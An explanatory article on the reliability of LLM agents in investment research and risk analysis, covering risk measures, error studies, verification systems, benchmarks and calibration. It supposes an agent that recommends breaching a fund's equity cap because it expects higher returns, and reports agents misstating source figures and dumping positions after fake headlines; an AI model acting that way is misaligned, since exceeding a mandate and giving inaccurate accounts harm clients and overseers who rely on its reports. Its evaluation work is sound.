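# Safety and reliability of LLM agents in investment and risk analysis

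## What do LLM agents do in investment and risk analysis?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a task, run other software, and complete the task with the results. Banks, asset managers and retail trading platforms have begun to use agents to research companies, recommend investments and estimate how much a portfolio could lose in bad markets. Analysts have done this work for decades with spreadsheets and statistical models. An agent chooses many of the steps itself and writes up the result, which makes an answer quick to get but harder to check.

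### From language model to agent

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It answers a question by generating one fragment after another, usually choosing with some randomness among the likelier ones. An analyst who asks the same question twice may therefore get different answers. On its own, the model also has no access to this morning's bond prices, only to what it learned from its training text.

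A simple chatbot puts that model behind a text box and replies from its training and from whatever the user pastes in. An agent adds machinery around the model. On the definition in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an agentic system receives a goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools, observes the intermediate results and revises its approach. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as a filings database, a calculator or a trading system. Agents also keep a memory: the running text of the current task, and often a searchable store of earlier documents and decisions. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, sort the parts of a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the market's response feeding into the next round. The recorded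 sequence of steps, tool calls and results is the agent's trace. (Many consumer chatbots now search the web and run code, so the boundary between chatbot and agent is a matter of degree.)

A conventional quantitative model applies a fixed calculation to a fixed set of numbers and returns a number. *The Evolution of Alpha in Finance Harnessing Human Insight and LLM Agents* (Islam, 2025) reviews these older methods. Statistical models are easy to interpret, but they need structured data, assume linear relationships and become fragile when markets shift. Classical machine learning can handle non-linear patterns but still works mostly on tables. An agent, by contrast, can read a central bank's statement, a bond prospectus and a spreadsheet in a single task, and it can call a conventional model as one of its tools.

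A risk manager who tested a quantitative model in March knows that the same calculation will run in June unless somebody changes it, but an agent's flexibility means it may choose a different calculation each time. In guidance of October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, said that an agent's actions and capabilities can also change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

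### The measures behind a pension fund's question

Suppose an analyst at a pension fund asks an LLM agent whether the fund should keep its 60 million in equities (shares in companies) and 40 million in long-dated government bonds, and how much it would lose in a severe downturn. Long-dated government bonds are loans to a state that fall due in perhaps twenty or thirty years, and their prices drop when interest rates rise. An answer needs a few standard measures, which the made-up figures below illustrate.

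Return is the gain or loss over a period, including income, as a share of the starting value. If the equities return 8% in a year and the bonds 3%, the fund earns 4.8 million plus 1.2 million, or 6% of its 100 million.

Volatility is how widely returns vary around their average, usually measured by the standard deviation. An investment that returns +20%, −10%, +20% and −10% in four successive years has an average return of 5%. Each year's return is 15 percentage points away from that average, so the volatility is 15%.

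Correlation runs from −1 to +1 and describes how far two investments move together. Say the equities have a volatility of 15% and the bonds 10%. On the fund's holdings that comes to 9 million and 4 million a year, and the volatility of the whole fund, σ, follows from

σ² = 9² + 4² + 2 × ρ × 9 × 4

where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = −0.3, when bonds tend to rise as shares fall, σ is about 8.7 million. At ρ = +0.5 it is about 11.5 million. The holdings are identical and the risk is a third higher.

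Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that the fund should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Suppose next year has a hundred equally likely outcomes, and the six worst are losses of 12, 14, 16, 19, 23 and 33 million. Five of the hundred are worse than 12 million, so the one-year 95% VaR is 12 million. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those five cases, or 21 million. If the worst loss were 63 million instead, expected shortfall would rise to 27 million, but VaR would stay at 12 million because it doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it.

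### From the request to a decision

The agent begins with a plan: look up the holdings and the fund's investment rules, fetch price histories, calculate the risk, construct a downturn scenario, and write a recommendation. The plan itself can contain an error. For example, a pension fund must pay pensions for decades, and these obligations, like long-dated bonds, rise in value when interest rates fall. If the agent plans as though the fund were an ordinary investor with 100 million to grow, it will leave the obligations out, and it can then carry out every later step correctly and still answer the wrong question.

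Next, the agent retrieves the holdings from a database, prices from a data vendor, and perhaps the outlook from a news service. It may fetch last quarter's holdings or the wrong price series, or take in false information. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) traded a single position. All three sold the entire position after one fake headline. They did the same when given the fake press release that misled human traders in 2000 and wiped 2.2 billion dollars off Emulex's market value in 16 minutes.

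Then the agent calculates, ideally by passing the numbers to a calculator or to code instead of generating the digits as text. Suppose it chose a historical period when bonds rose whenever shares fell, so it uses a correlation of −0.3, although +0.5 would describe current markets. Under the common assumption that returns follow a bell curve, the 95% VaR lies 1.645 standard deviations below the average return of 6 million. The agent gets a VaR of about 8 million, but would have got 13 million with the better correlation. The arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who reruns the calculation on the same inputs will also get 8 million.

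For the second half of the request, the agent needs a scenario with an assumed fall in equities and an assumed move in bonds, which it multiplies by the holdings. The analyst wrote only "severe", so the agent has to decide how large the moves are and whether bonds rise or fall. If it relies on the same stretch of history, it will repeat the mistaken correlation and assume that bonds will gain, which makes the portfolio look safer.

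The agent then writes up its recommendation, which is to keep the present split, with a VaR of 8 million, well within the fund's tolerance. The memo gives this result and perhaps a general caution about past performance, but the choice of historical period may appear only in the trace.

The last step is a human decision by the investment committee, which reads the memo and can reject the advice. The committee sees less of the work than any person or system earlier in the chain. The June 2026 draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) names over-reliance and automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output, among the factors that weaken human oversight. It also lists as a misconception the idea that human involvement by itself ensures effective oversight. To catch the error in this example, the committee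 has to ask which years the correlation came from, and nothing in the memo prompts it to do so.

### When advice becomes a trade

An agent advises when its output goes to a person who then decides, and executes when one of its own tool calls places the order. The pension fund's agent looks like a clear case of advice, and most of the analysis that follows concerns this kind of decision support.

A small change to the software around an agent can let its estimate determine the size of a trade, even if the agent has no permission to trade. Suppose the agent only supplies an estimate of the fund's VaR, and an ordinary program compares it each night with a limit of 10 million. If the estimate is higher, the program sells equities and bonds in proportion for cash until VaR is back at the limit. An estimate of 8 million triggers no sale. An estimate of 13 million causes the program to sell about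 23 million of assets, without anyone reviewing the estimate first.

Researchers have not agreed on a boundary between advising and trading either. Xia and colleagues describe trading agents as decision-support pipelines, even though the pipelines turn market observations into executable actions. Their survey counts a portfolio allocation as a tradable action, alongside orders and position changes, so a suggestion to move the fund to a 50/50 split would count. Wang and Saxena separate agents that search for signals of future profit from agents that buy and sell, but note that the first group often feeds the second. Designs labelled as trading agents may also lack the means to trade. Wang and Saxena audited the released code of seven published trading-agent designs and found that none contained a path for executing orders. Tracing an agent's output to the first person who could stop it is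 more informative than relying on the agent's label.

How much that person still has to decide also varies. The Financial Stability Board draft describes research agents at large banks and broker-dealers that compare hedging strategies (ways to offset a possible loss) by analysing several sources of market data in real time. It also reports that institutions are exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare the execution instructions. A trader must still choose between the hedges an agent compares, but only has to approve an order the agent has completed. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final October guidance calls for firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

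### How widely do firms use them?

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that ran from October 2025 to January 2026, 52% of financial firms reported at least piloting agentic AI, a figure that is widely cited. This includes 29% that were piloting it and 23% that had gone further. The industry sample had 352 firms, of which 203 were fintechs and 149 were traditional institutions. Fintechs reported higher adoption (57%) than traditional institutions (45%).

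More than a third of the 352 firms had fewer than 50 employees, and only 19 had more than 50,000. Participation was voluntary, the centre did not independently verify any of the answers, and it warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. The 52% therefore describes a sample of interested and often small firms, not the banking industry worldwide. The 23% for deployment beyond pilots looks less inflated, since the same report cites a survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which 21% of institutions had put agents into production. However, NVIDIA sells the hardware and so has an interest in reporting a high number.

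Neither figure shows what the agents do. The closest evidence is a separate question in the Cambridge survey about the uses of all kinds of AI, from older statistical learning to language models.

| Use of AI (any kind) | Firms piloting or deploying |
|---|---|
| Process automation | 79% |
| Software development | 75% |
| Customer support | 74% |
| Fraud detection | 57% |
| Investment research and idea generation | 52% |
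| Market risk | 39% |
| Trading and portfolio intelligence | 32% |
| Professional financial advice | 28% |
| Investment risk | 27% |

The 52% figure for investment research is separate from the identical figure for agents. Only 18% of firms had fully deployed AI for investment research, against 42% for software development. The question covered all AI, so the 27% for investment risk is better taken as an upper limit on agent use in this sample than as an estimate of it. Firms have generally adopted AI first where the business case is established and a mistake can do limited damage. Reuters reporting carried by TechCentral (2026) fits this pattern, listing fraud detection, customer service and back-office functions as the places where financial firms already use agents.

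In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board found little evidence that financial institutions were using generative AI to trade with full autonomy. Retail customers may be moving faster. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood had reported by September 2026. This count doesn't measure how much money the agents control or how often they trade without asking for approval, but it does mean that the caution seen at banks doesn't represent the whole market.

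### Capable, reliable, within limits

People who ask whether these agents "work" are often asking several questions at once. One is about capability, or whether the agent can do the task at all. An agent has shown capability if it retrieves the right holdings, calculates a sound VaR and writes a sensible memo for the pension fund even once.

Reliability is how often that happens across different funds, wordings of the request and repeated runs. Long tasks reduce it. If planning, retrieval, calculation, scenario analysis and recommendation each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the whole analysis succeeds only about 77% of the time. An average success rate also doesn't show which requests fail. If an agent answers 90% of requests correctly and its errors are random, running a request again will often expose the problem. But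 if the errors occur every time a fund holds inflation-linked bonds, a second run will give the same wrong answer.

The remaining question is whether the agent respects constraints. Clients and institutions set a mandate that defines a portfolio's aims and limits, and a limit can bind when breaking it looks profitable. Suppose the pension fund's rules cap equities at 60%. An agent might forecast well, calculate correctly and still recommend 70% because it expects shares to do well. That agent would score well on a test of accuracy. To find the fault, a test must include a case where exceeding the cap would raise the expected return, and someone must check the recommendation against the written rule.

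## Where do the figures in an agent's analysis go wrong?

An agent that respects every limit in the mandate can still give the client a wrong number. The strongest current models rarely invent numbers. More often, they take a number from a real filing and calculate correctly, but the number belongs to a different year, table or company from the one the memo names. These errors are hard to catch because they pass the obvious checks that the number appears in the filing and that the calculation is correct.

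### How a real number becomes a wrong answer

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 190 wrong answers that agents gave to questions about company accounts. These were more than half of the 357 multi-step analyses in Agent Finance Reasoning, a dataset that Snorkel AI released in 2025. The dataset covers agents built on five language models and includes a trace for each analysis.

An agent can go wrong at the start of an analysis by choosing the wrong table. In one case, an agent was asked how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. It needed income from continuing operations but queried the table of total income before tax, and reported that income outside the United States had fallen 8.9% when it had risen 65.6%.

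Agents can also use figures from the wrong period. One agent, asked whether Walmart or Tesla had the lower concentration ratio, compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. If a test of past trading decisions lets an agent use figures published after the date of the decision, the test has look-ahead bias.

Agents can also get units wrong. Some tables are in dollars and others in thousands or millions, so a misread heading can change a figure a thousandfold. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) recorded Claude Opus 5.5 reading a JPMorgan executive-pay table as if it were in thousands of dollars when it was in dollars, which turned a balance of $542 into "$0.54 million".

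With the right inputs in hand, an agent can still choose the wrong formula. In another of the cases that Guan and colleagues describe, the question was how significant the Resource Industries segment is to Caterpillar. The agent divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. It should have divided by the revenue of all reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. It had retrieved both denominators and used the wrong one. (Plenty of readers would accept 19.1% as a reasonable answer to that question, which is part of the difficulty.)

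Finally, an agent can misread its own correct result. One agent worked out how lower interest rates would affect Citibank's pension expense, calculated −27 + 21 = −6, and reported a $6 million increase. Another found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations are due in more than five years, called this the majority, and concluded that the company faced little near-term pressure on its cash.

Guan and colleagues put each of the 190 wrong answers into one category, according to the earliest cause of the error.

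| Earliest cause | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Mismatched company, unit, metric or accounting basis | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error | 2 | 1.1% |

These labels should be treated with some caution because a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) assigned each one in a single call, and no human validated them. Classifying errors by their earliest cause also raises the count for sourcing, because an agent looks things up before it calculates. If it fetches the wrong table and then misuses the formula, only the sourcing error is counted. The sourcing category is also broad, covering both figures with no support and genuine figures taken from the wrong place.

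The small share of arithmetic errors is harder to attribute to mislabeling. Even if one in ten of the 190 errors were mislabeled, and all 19 of those were really arithmetic slips, arithmetic would account for only 21 of the 190.

### Why rerunning the calculation misses most errors

A reviewer who reruns an agent's calculation checks the step that fails least often. Going by the labels above, this would expose about one error in a hundred. Rerunning the Walmart analysis on the same table would again give an 8.9% fall in income outside the United States. The pension fund's VaR would also be wrong again, because its correlation would still come from the wrong years.

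A more careful reviewer would also look up each number in the filing. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this would catch, using a benchmark of 540 fixed questions with known answers over 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) archive. In October 2026 they reported results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The scoring software separately checked the digits and the meaning of each number in an answer. The digits passed if they matched the cited source or, for a calculated figure, if the result followed from the agent's inputs. The meaning passed if the number referred to the company, accounting concept, period, unit and scope that the answer claimed. The benchmark's term for a number that passes on digits but fails on meaning is a "right number, wrong account" error.

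For example, one question asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in the group's filings as the holding of a single firm within the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A reviewer who searched the filings for "256" would find it and could wrongly accept the answer.

The digits passed the software's check in 95% to 99% of the claims it could score. Claims with the right number but the wrong account made up 5.3% of GPT-6 Astra's claims, 6.2% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 14.9% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. These errors made up 67.5% to 81.8% of the failing claims, depending on the agent. DeepSeek's rate may be higher partly because it answered more of the requests. It declined to give 3% of the requested figures, compared with about 17% for Claude and 18% for GPT.

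Many of these errors come from rules that the filing doesn't print beside the number. Large investment managers report their US shareholdings each quarter on the SEC's Form 13F. They reported values in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and have used dollars since, so an agent that compares holdings across that date must account for the change. To total a group's holdings, it must also identify which affiliated firms count. On questions about group totals, about 91% of claims had the right digits, but fewer than half had the right meaning.

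*NumTrace* and the first study classify some of the same mistakes differently, so *NumTrace* may seem to contradict the finding that sourcing causes most errors. For example, the agent's use of the wrong Walmart table is a sourcing error under the first study's categories, but a real number from the wrong account under *NumTrace*'s.

The exact rates depend heavily on the scoring software. When Zhu and colleagues fixed faults in it, the share of Claude's claims that passed the check on meaning rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, though Claude's answers were unchanged. The definition is also broad, since it counts correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. These errors still made up 54% to 72% of failing claims after excluding calculated results that failed only because they differed from the reference answer. A financial analyst reviewed a sample by hand and found the same pattern in 86% of the failing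 claims. The figures for group totals are less reliable because they come from only nine groups.

The search software also causes some of the errors. The agents could use only a fixed search of the documents, and in a separate trial the same kind of search found all the necessary passages for 57% of questions. An agent that could browse and open whole filings might do better.

### How often do current agents get the answer right?

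Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) gives such agents more freedom. It tests them on the work of junior financial analysts, using public company filings, and provides six tools, including SEC filing search, web search and a calculator. As of 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score of the 81 models, at 65.40%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59%. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.54% and ranked 34th, behind several much cheaper models.

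These scores allow partial credit, but an answer gets nothing if it fails a check on a fact or number that graders consider essential. Under a stricter rule that requires an answer to pass every check, the best model succeeds only about half the time. Vals AI gives the top score as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. Three language models grade the answers, so the scores also contain some grading error.

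Performance also varies widely by task. The leading model scored 84.8% on analysing company earnings. The best scores were 52.0% on comparing valuations across companies, which requires reconciling figures from several filings, and 34.5% on building financial models. Most of the stronger models used the calculator more than any other tool, which may help explain why simple arithmetic errors are uncommon.

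The test has become harder, so the 65% figure is not evidence that progress has stalled. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 led an older version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), with 64.37%, but it scored only 51.51% on version 2, which has harder questions and stricter grading. Vals AI has already replaced version 2 with version 2.1.

A large bank might connect an agent to far more than six tools. *FinToolSyn* (2026) introduces FinToolBench, a set of 843 cases in which a model has to find what it needs among 43,066 financial tools. Many older tests give the model exactly the tools that the task requires, so they don't test whether it can find them. The main weakness may come after the tool is chosen, though. Zhu and colleagues report that on an earlier benchmark, FinTrace, models selected tools well but made poor use of what the tools returned.

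An agent may also fail a task that it has already solved. On AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark of analyst tasks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 81% of tasks at least once in five runs but only 41% on all five. The most common problem was committing early to a wrong interpretation of the task, which appeared in 57% of the failures the firm classified.

### From one wrong claim to a wrong memo

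Clients mostly read whole memos, and a memo gives an agent many chances to be wrong. Suppose a memo makes 40 factual claims, each with an independent 2% chance of error. The chance that all 40 are correct is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one error is about 55%. In general, with n claims and an error rate of p, it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in 1,440 memos that four agents wrote for the study in June and August 2026, covering 30 US-listed companies and 12 quarters. Software split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the company's official documents. It counted a claim as refuted only if the documents directly contradicted it.

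Less than 2% of each agent's claims were refuted, yet about four in ten memos contained at least one refuted claim. The fourth column below shows the formula's result for each agent, given its average number of claims and error rate.

| Model behind the agent | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Expected memos with an error, if independent | Actual memos with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% |
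| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% |
| qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% |

The actual figures are lower because errors cluster, as Luo and colleagues warn they may. The gap is widest for GPT-5.5, which wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. The same mistake of this kind can recur throughout a memo. In its memo on Home Depot, GPT-5.5 stated in three sections that comparable sales growth was "not disclosed", although the company had reported a rise of 0.8%. So GPT-5.5 produced the most memos with no refuted claim, but its faulty memos averaged three refuted claims, about twice as many as those of the other agents.

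The four-in-ten figure overstates the share of memos that would mislead an investor, because it counts every contradiction, however trivial. Human reviewers also upheld only 188 of the 200 "refuted" labels they examined.

Other features of the study suggest that the figure is too low. The researchers gave each agent the right documents for the right company and quarter, which removed much of the searching that an analyst's agent would have to do. The software could neither confirm nor refute another 5% to 11% of claims, and those don't count as errors. The paper also has blank placeholders for the results of its audit of "verified" claims, so readers can't tell how many errors the software passed as correct.

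The memo doesn't show which of its claims are wrong, so a reader who needs every figure to be right has to check all fifty or so. That uses up much of the time the agent saved.

### Letting fixed rules decide

One way to automate that work is to ask a second language model, called an LLM judge, whether the answer looks right. But the judge's verdict doesn't show which checks the answer failed, or whether the judge ran any.

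Guan and colleagues' system, also called FinVerify, divides the job differently, using a language model to gather the evidence and software with fixed rules to make the decision.

In the basic design, the model reads the question, the source documents and the agent's trace. For each number in the calculation, it quotes the source word for word and records the company, period, unit and accounting basis. The software searches the source for each quotation and discards any it can't find, so the model can't support a claim with an invented passage. The model can still attach the wrong period to a genuine quotation, and the study doesn't measure how often this happens.

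Fixed rules then select the checks that apply. They can test whether:

- the source was public by the date of the decision;
- each number appears in the source;
- the numbers in a comparison share the same period, unit and company;
- the calculation reproduces the answer and agrees with the company's own accounting totals;
- the formula matches the standard definition, or the one in the question.

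The software accepts the claim only if it passes every check that applies, and rejects it if a check proves a violation. If the evidence is insufficient, the software leaves the decision to a person.

A question about Texas Instruments shows what the rules add. It asked for the company's total current assets in fiscal 2025, and the candidate answer was $8,946 million. The model traced this to four items in the filing:

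3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946

All four of the agent's numbers were in the filing, their periods and units matched, and the agent added them correctly. But the machine-readable formula that the company files for its total includes a fifth item, inventory of $4,804 million. The correct total was $13,750 million, so the software rejected the answer.

### What the remaining errors mean for a user

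In the test closest to an agent's real work, Guan and colleagues used the 357 analyses in the Snorkel dataset to compare FinVerify with an LLM judge and with no checking. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right.

| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | No verdict | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 167 | 190 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.8% |
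| LLM judge | 155 | 120 | 12 | 69 | 1 | 56.4% |
| FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 65 | 135 | 67 | 76.7% |

FinVerify cut the number of wrong answers that got through from 190 to 21. However, those 21 made up nearly a quarter of the 90 answers it accepted, so a portfolio manager could not reasonably assume that an accepted answer was correct.

FinVerify reached a verdict on 81.2% of the answers, but most of those verdicts were rejections. It accepted only a quarter of all the answers and rejected 65 correct ones. A firm that used it would see far fewer wrong numbers but have to review many more answers by hand. Guan and colleagues present the system as an aid to human reviewers and warn that an accepted claim is not an audit opinion.

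The comparison with the LLM judge somewhat favours FinVerify, because the judge worked from a simple prompt and had no access to the filing tables that FinVerify used. The researchers also tested FinVerify on the same 190 errors from which they had derived its five types of check, so it may do worse on new errors.

Every language-model step used Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores 31% on version 2 of Vals AI's test, compared with 54% for the newer Claude Haiku 5.5. A stronger model might extract the evidence more accurately, but it might also be a better judge.

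### Why machine-readable filings make such a difference

FinVerify did far better on a set of 600 answers about subtotals in US company accounts. It accepted 485 of them, of which only one was wrong, a precision of 99.8%. US companies file their accounts in a format called XBRL, which labels each number with its company, accounting concept, period and unit. The filings also state how items add up to subtotals. The software can therefore calculate the right answer without interpreting a passage of text.

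The main benefit of FinVerify's fixed rules on these questions was that they rejected only 17 correct answers, while the LLM judge rejected 247. The judge was nearly as precise, at 98.4%.

The questions were also unusually suitable for this method. Almost all of them (591 of 600) asked for a total that the system could confirm using the company's own filed formula. When Guan and colleagues gave the system only a passage of text and a table, its rules had much less information to check answers against. On one such set, TAT-QA, the system accepted 43 of the 54 wrong numerical answers and rejected only four. The accepted answers were consistent with the text, and the system had no independent figure that contradicted them.

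Labels of this kind clearly help the software that checks an answer, but it is less certain that they would help the agent that writes it. The agents in *NumTrace* read plain text with the labels left out, and they did about as well on financial statements, which normally have labels, as on unlabelled tables of executives' deferred pay. Zhu and colleagues caution that the tasks differ in difficulty, and they have not tested agents with access to the labels.

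Much of what an investor wants to know is not in any filing. For the pension fund, a rule could check the agent's list of holdings against the fund's records and the agent's prices against a data vendor's. But no filing gives next year's correlation between shares and bonds, so such a rule would have passed the historical figure that the agent used.

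## How well does an agent know when it may be wrong?

When no document can confirm a figure, the reader depends on the agent's own estimate of how uncertain the figure is. The pension fund's memo could give a range for next year's return, or a probability that shares and bonds will fall together. These estimates help the investment committee only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. An agent is overconfident if it overestimates its probability of being right or gives ranges that are too narrow compared with actual results.

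A single forecast can't show how well an agent knows when it may be wrong. If an agent puts the chance of a rate cut at 70% and no cut comes, the forecast may still have been sound, so researchers score many forecasts together.

### Scoring a probability

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and results. The researcher sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability, usually ten groups of ten percentage points each. The error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate, weighted by the size of each group:

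ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in group b and N is the total. Suppose an agent makes 60 forecasts at 70% confidence and gets 42 right, then makes 40 at 90% and gets 28 right. The first group has no gap and the second has a gap of 20 points, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

An agent can have no calibration error and still be useless. If a share rises on 53% of days, an agent that forecasts a 53% chance of a rise every morning is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts never distinguish the days when the share rises from the days when it doesn't.

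The Brier score takes account of both. It is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. An agent that gives 90% to events that happen 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, which takes no knowledge of the events. The best constant answer is 60%, which scores 0.24. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving its real estimate.

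Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some questions are easier to predict than others. Forecasts of fair coin tosses can't average below 0.25 in the long run, while forecasts of whether the sun will rise tomorrow can score close to zero without any skill. A common solution is to compare each forecaster with a baseline on the same questions, such as always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes".

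### Scoring a range

Investors often need a range instead of a yes or no. The Winkler score, or interval score, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a range from L to U and an outcome r, it is

S = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from r to the range, if r falls outside it)

where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so each point by which the range misses adds ten points to the score. Lower is again better. A very wide range scores badly even when it contains the outcome, and a very narrow one scores badly when it doesn't.

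The agent's correlation for the pension fund was −0.3, and the better one was +0.5. If returns follow a bell curve around 6%, the agent's correlation gives an 80% range for next year's return of about −5% to 17%, while the better one gives about −9% to 21%. If the fund returns 6%, the agent's range scores 22 and the wider one 30, where lower is better. If the fund loses 12%, the agent's range scores 92 and the wider one 60. If the higher correlation is right, the agent's "80%" range will contain the actual return in only about two years out of three.

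*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) uses both scores to test financial agents. The agent forecasts a share's 15:55 price three times on the same day, at 9:30, 12:30 and 15:30 New York time. Each time, it gives a probability that the price will rise and an 80% range for the return. It receives only prices and news dated no later than the forecast, which prevents look-ahead bias. It can also write an explanation, which is not scored.

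The agent has to beat three simple rules: a coin toss, the recent frequency of rises, and a continuation of the last half-hour's movement. This design is sensible, but three forecasts of the same closing price are far from independent, and skill at forecasting a few hours ahead may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting a pension fund's next decade. The published trial had only 33 forecasts from one trading day, which is too few to rank any model.

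### What overconfidence costs

Overconfidence does the most damage when an investor uses stated probabilities to decide how much to stake. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, chooses the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. On an even-money bet, where a win pays the amount staked, the rule stakes the fraction f = 2p − 1 of current wealth, where p is the chance of winning. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so the average growth rate per bet is

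g = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Suppose an agent finds bets that it wins 55% of the time. It should stake 10% of its wealth on each one, and its wealth then grows by about 0.5% per bet. The table shows what happens when the agent misjudges this 55% chance.

| Agent's estimate of its chance | Stake | Growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 5% | +0.4% | 1.46 |
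| 55% | 10% | +0.5% | 1.65 |
| 60% | 20% | about 0 | 0.99 |
| 65% | 30% | −1.6% | 0.20 |

An agent that overestimates its chances by five percentage points loses all its growth. One that overestimates them by ten points loses about four-fifths of its wealth in a typical run of 100 bets, even though the odds favour it on every bet. Underconfidence is much less harmful. Ghosh and Devarakonda describe a more extreme agent that is right 55% of the time but 99% confident. Under the Kelly rule, it would stake 98% of its wealth, so one loss would leave it with 2%.

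Average final wealth doesn't show this damage. With a 30% stake, the average after 100 bets is about 19 times the starting amount, because a few lucky runs make enormous gains. Comparing the two agents by this average would therefore favor the one that ruins most of its users.

Brier scores hardly separate the two agents either. On these bets, the agent that estimates 55% scores 0.2475 and gains 65%, while the agent that estimates 65% scores 0.2575 and loses 80%. A difference of 0.01 in Brier score looks like noise on a leaderboard.

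Investors who know about this problem often stake only half of what the rule recommends. The agent that estimates 65% would then stake 15%, and its money would grow by almost 0.4% a bet instead of shrinking. In real portfolios, positions overlap and payoffs are rarely even, but the same problem can arise wherever software turns an agent's estimate into a position. For example, one program sold the pension fund's assets only when the agent's VaR exceeded a limit. If the agent's range is too narrow, its VaR is too low, and the fund keeps more risk than it intended.

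### Are the models overconfident?

Most published tests have found that they are, but by how much depends on the question and on how the researcher asks it.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. The test used 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and give a probability that the outcome would be "yes". The instructions told it to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

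The calibration errors ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Always predicting a 40% chance of "yes", its overall frequency, would have given a Brier score of about 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with 0.227.

The results for the other four models are doubtful because they often gave a probability that contradicted their answer. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but put the chance of "yes" below 50% only once. It probably gave its confidence in its own answer rather than the chance of "yes". On the 104 questions where its stated chance of "yes" was highest, about a third of the outcomes were "yes", but its answers at that level of confidence were right 72% of the time. This is possible only if many of those answers were "no".

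| Model | Calibration error | "No" answers | Times it put "yes" below 50% | Average confidence minus accuracy | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 4.5 points | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 9.4 points | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 16.0 points | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 12.3 points | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 14.8 points | 27.7% |

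The last two columns avoid the confusion because they compare a model's confidence in its answer with whether the answer was right. All five models were still overconfident. When their confidence was above 90%, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. But the gap between the best and worst models is much smaller than the calibration errors suggest, and four of the five may have done worse than the base rate more because of how they interpreted the instructions than because of how they forecast.

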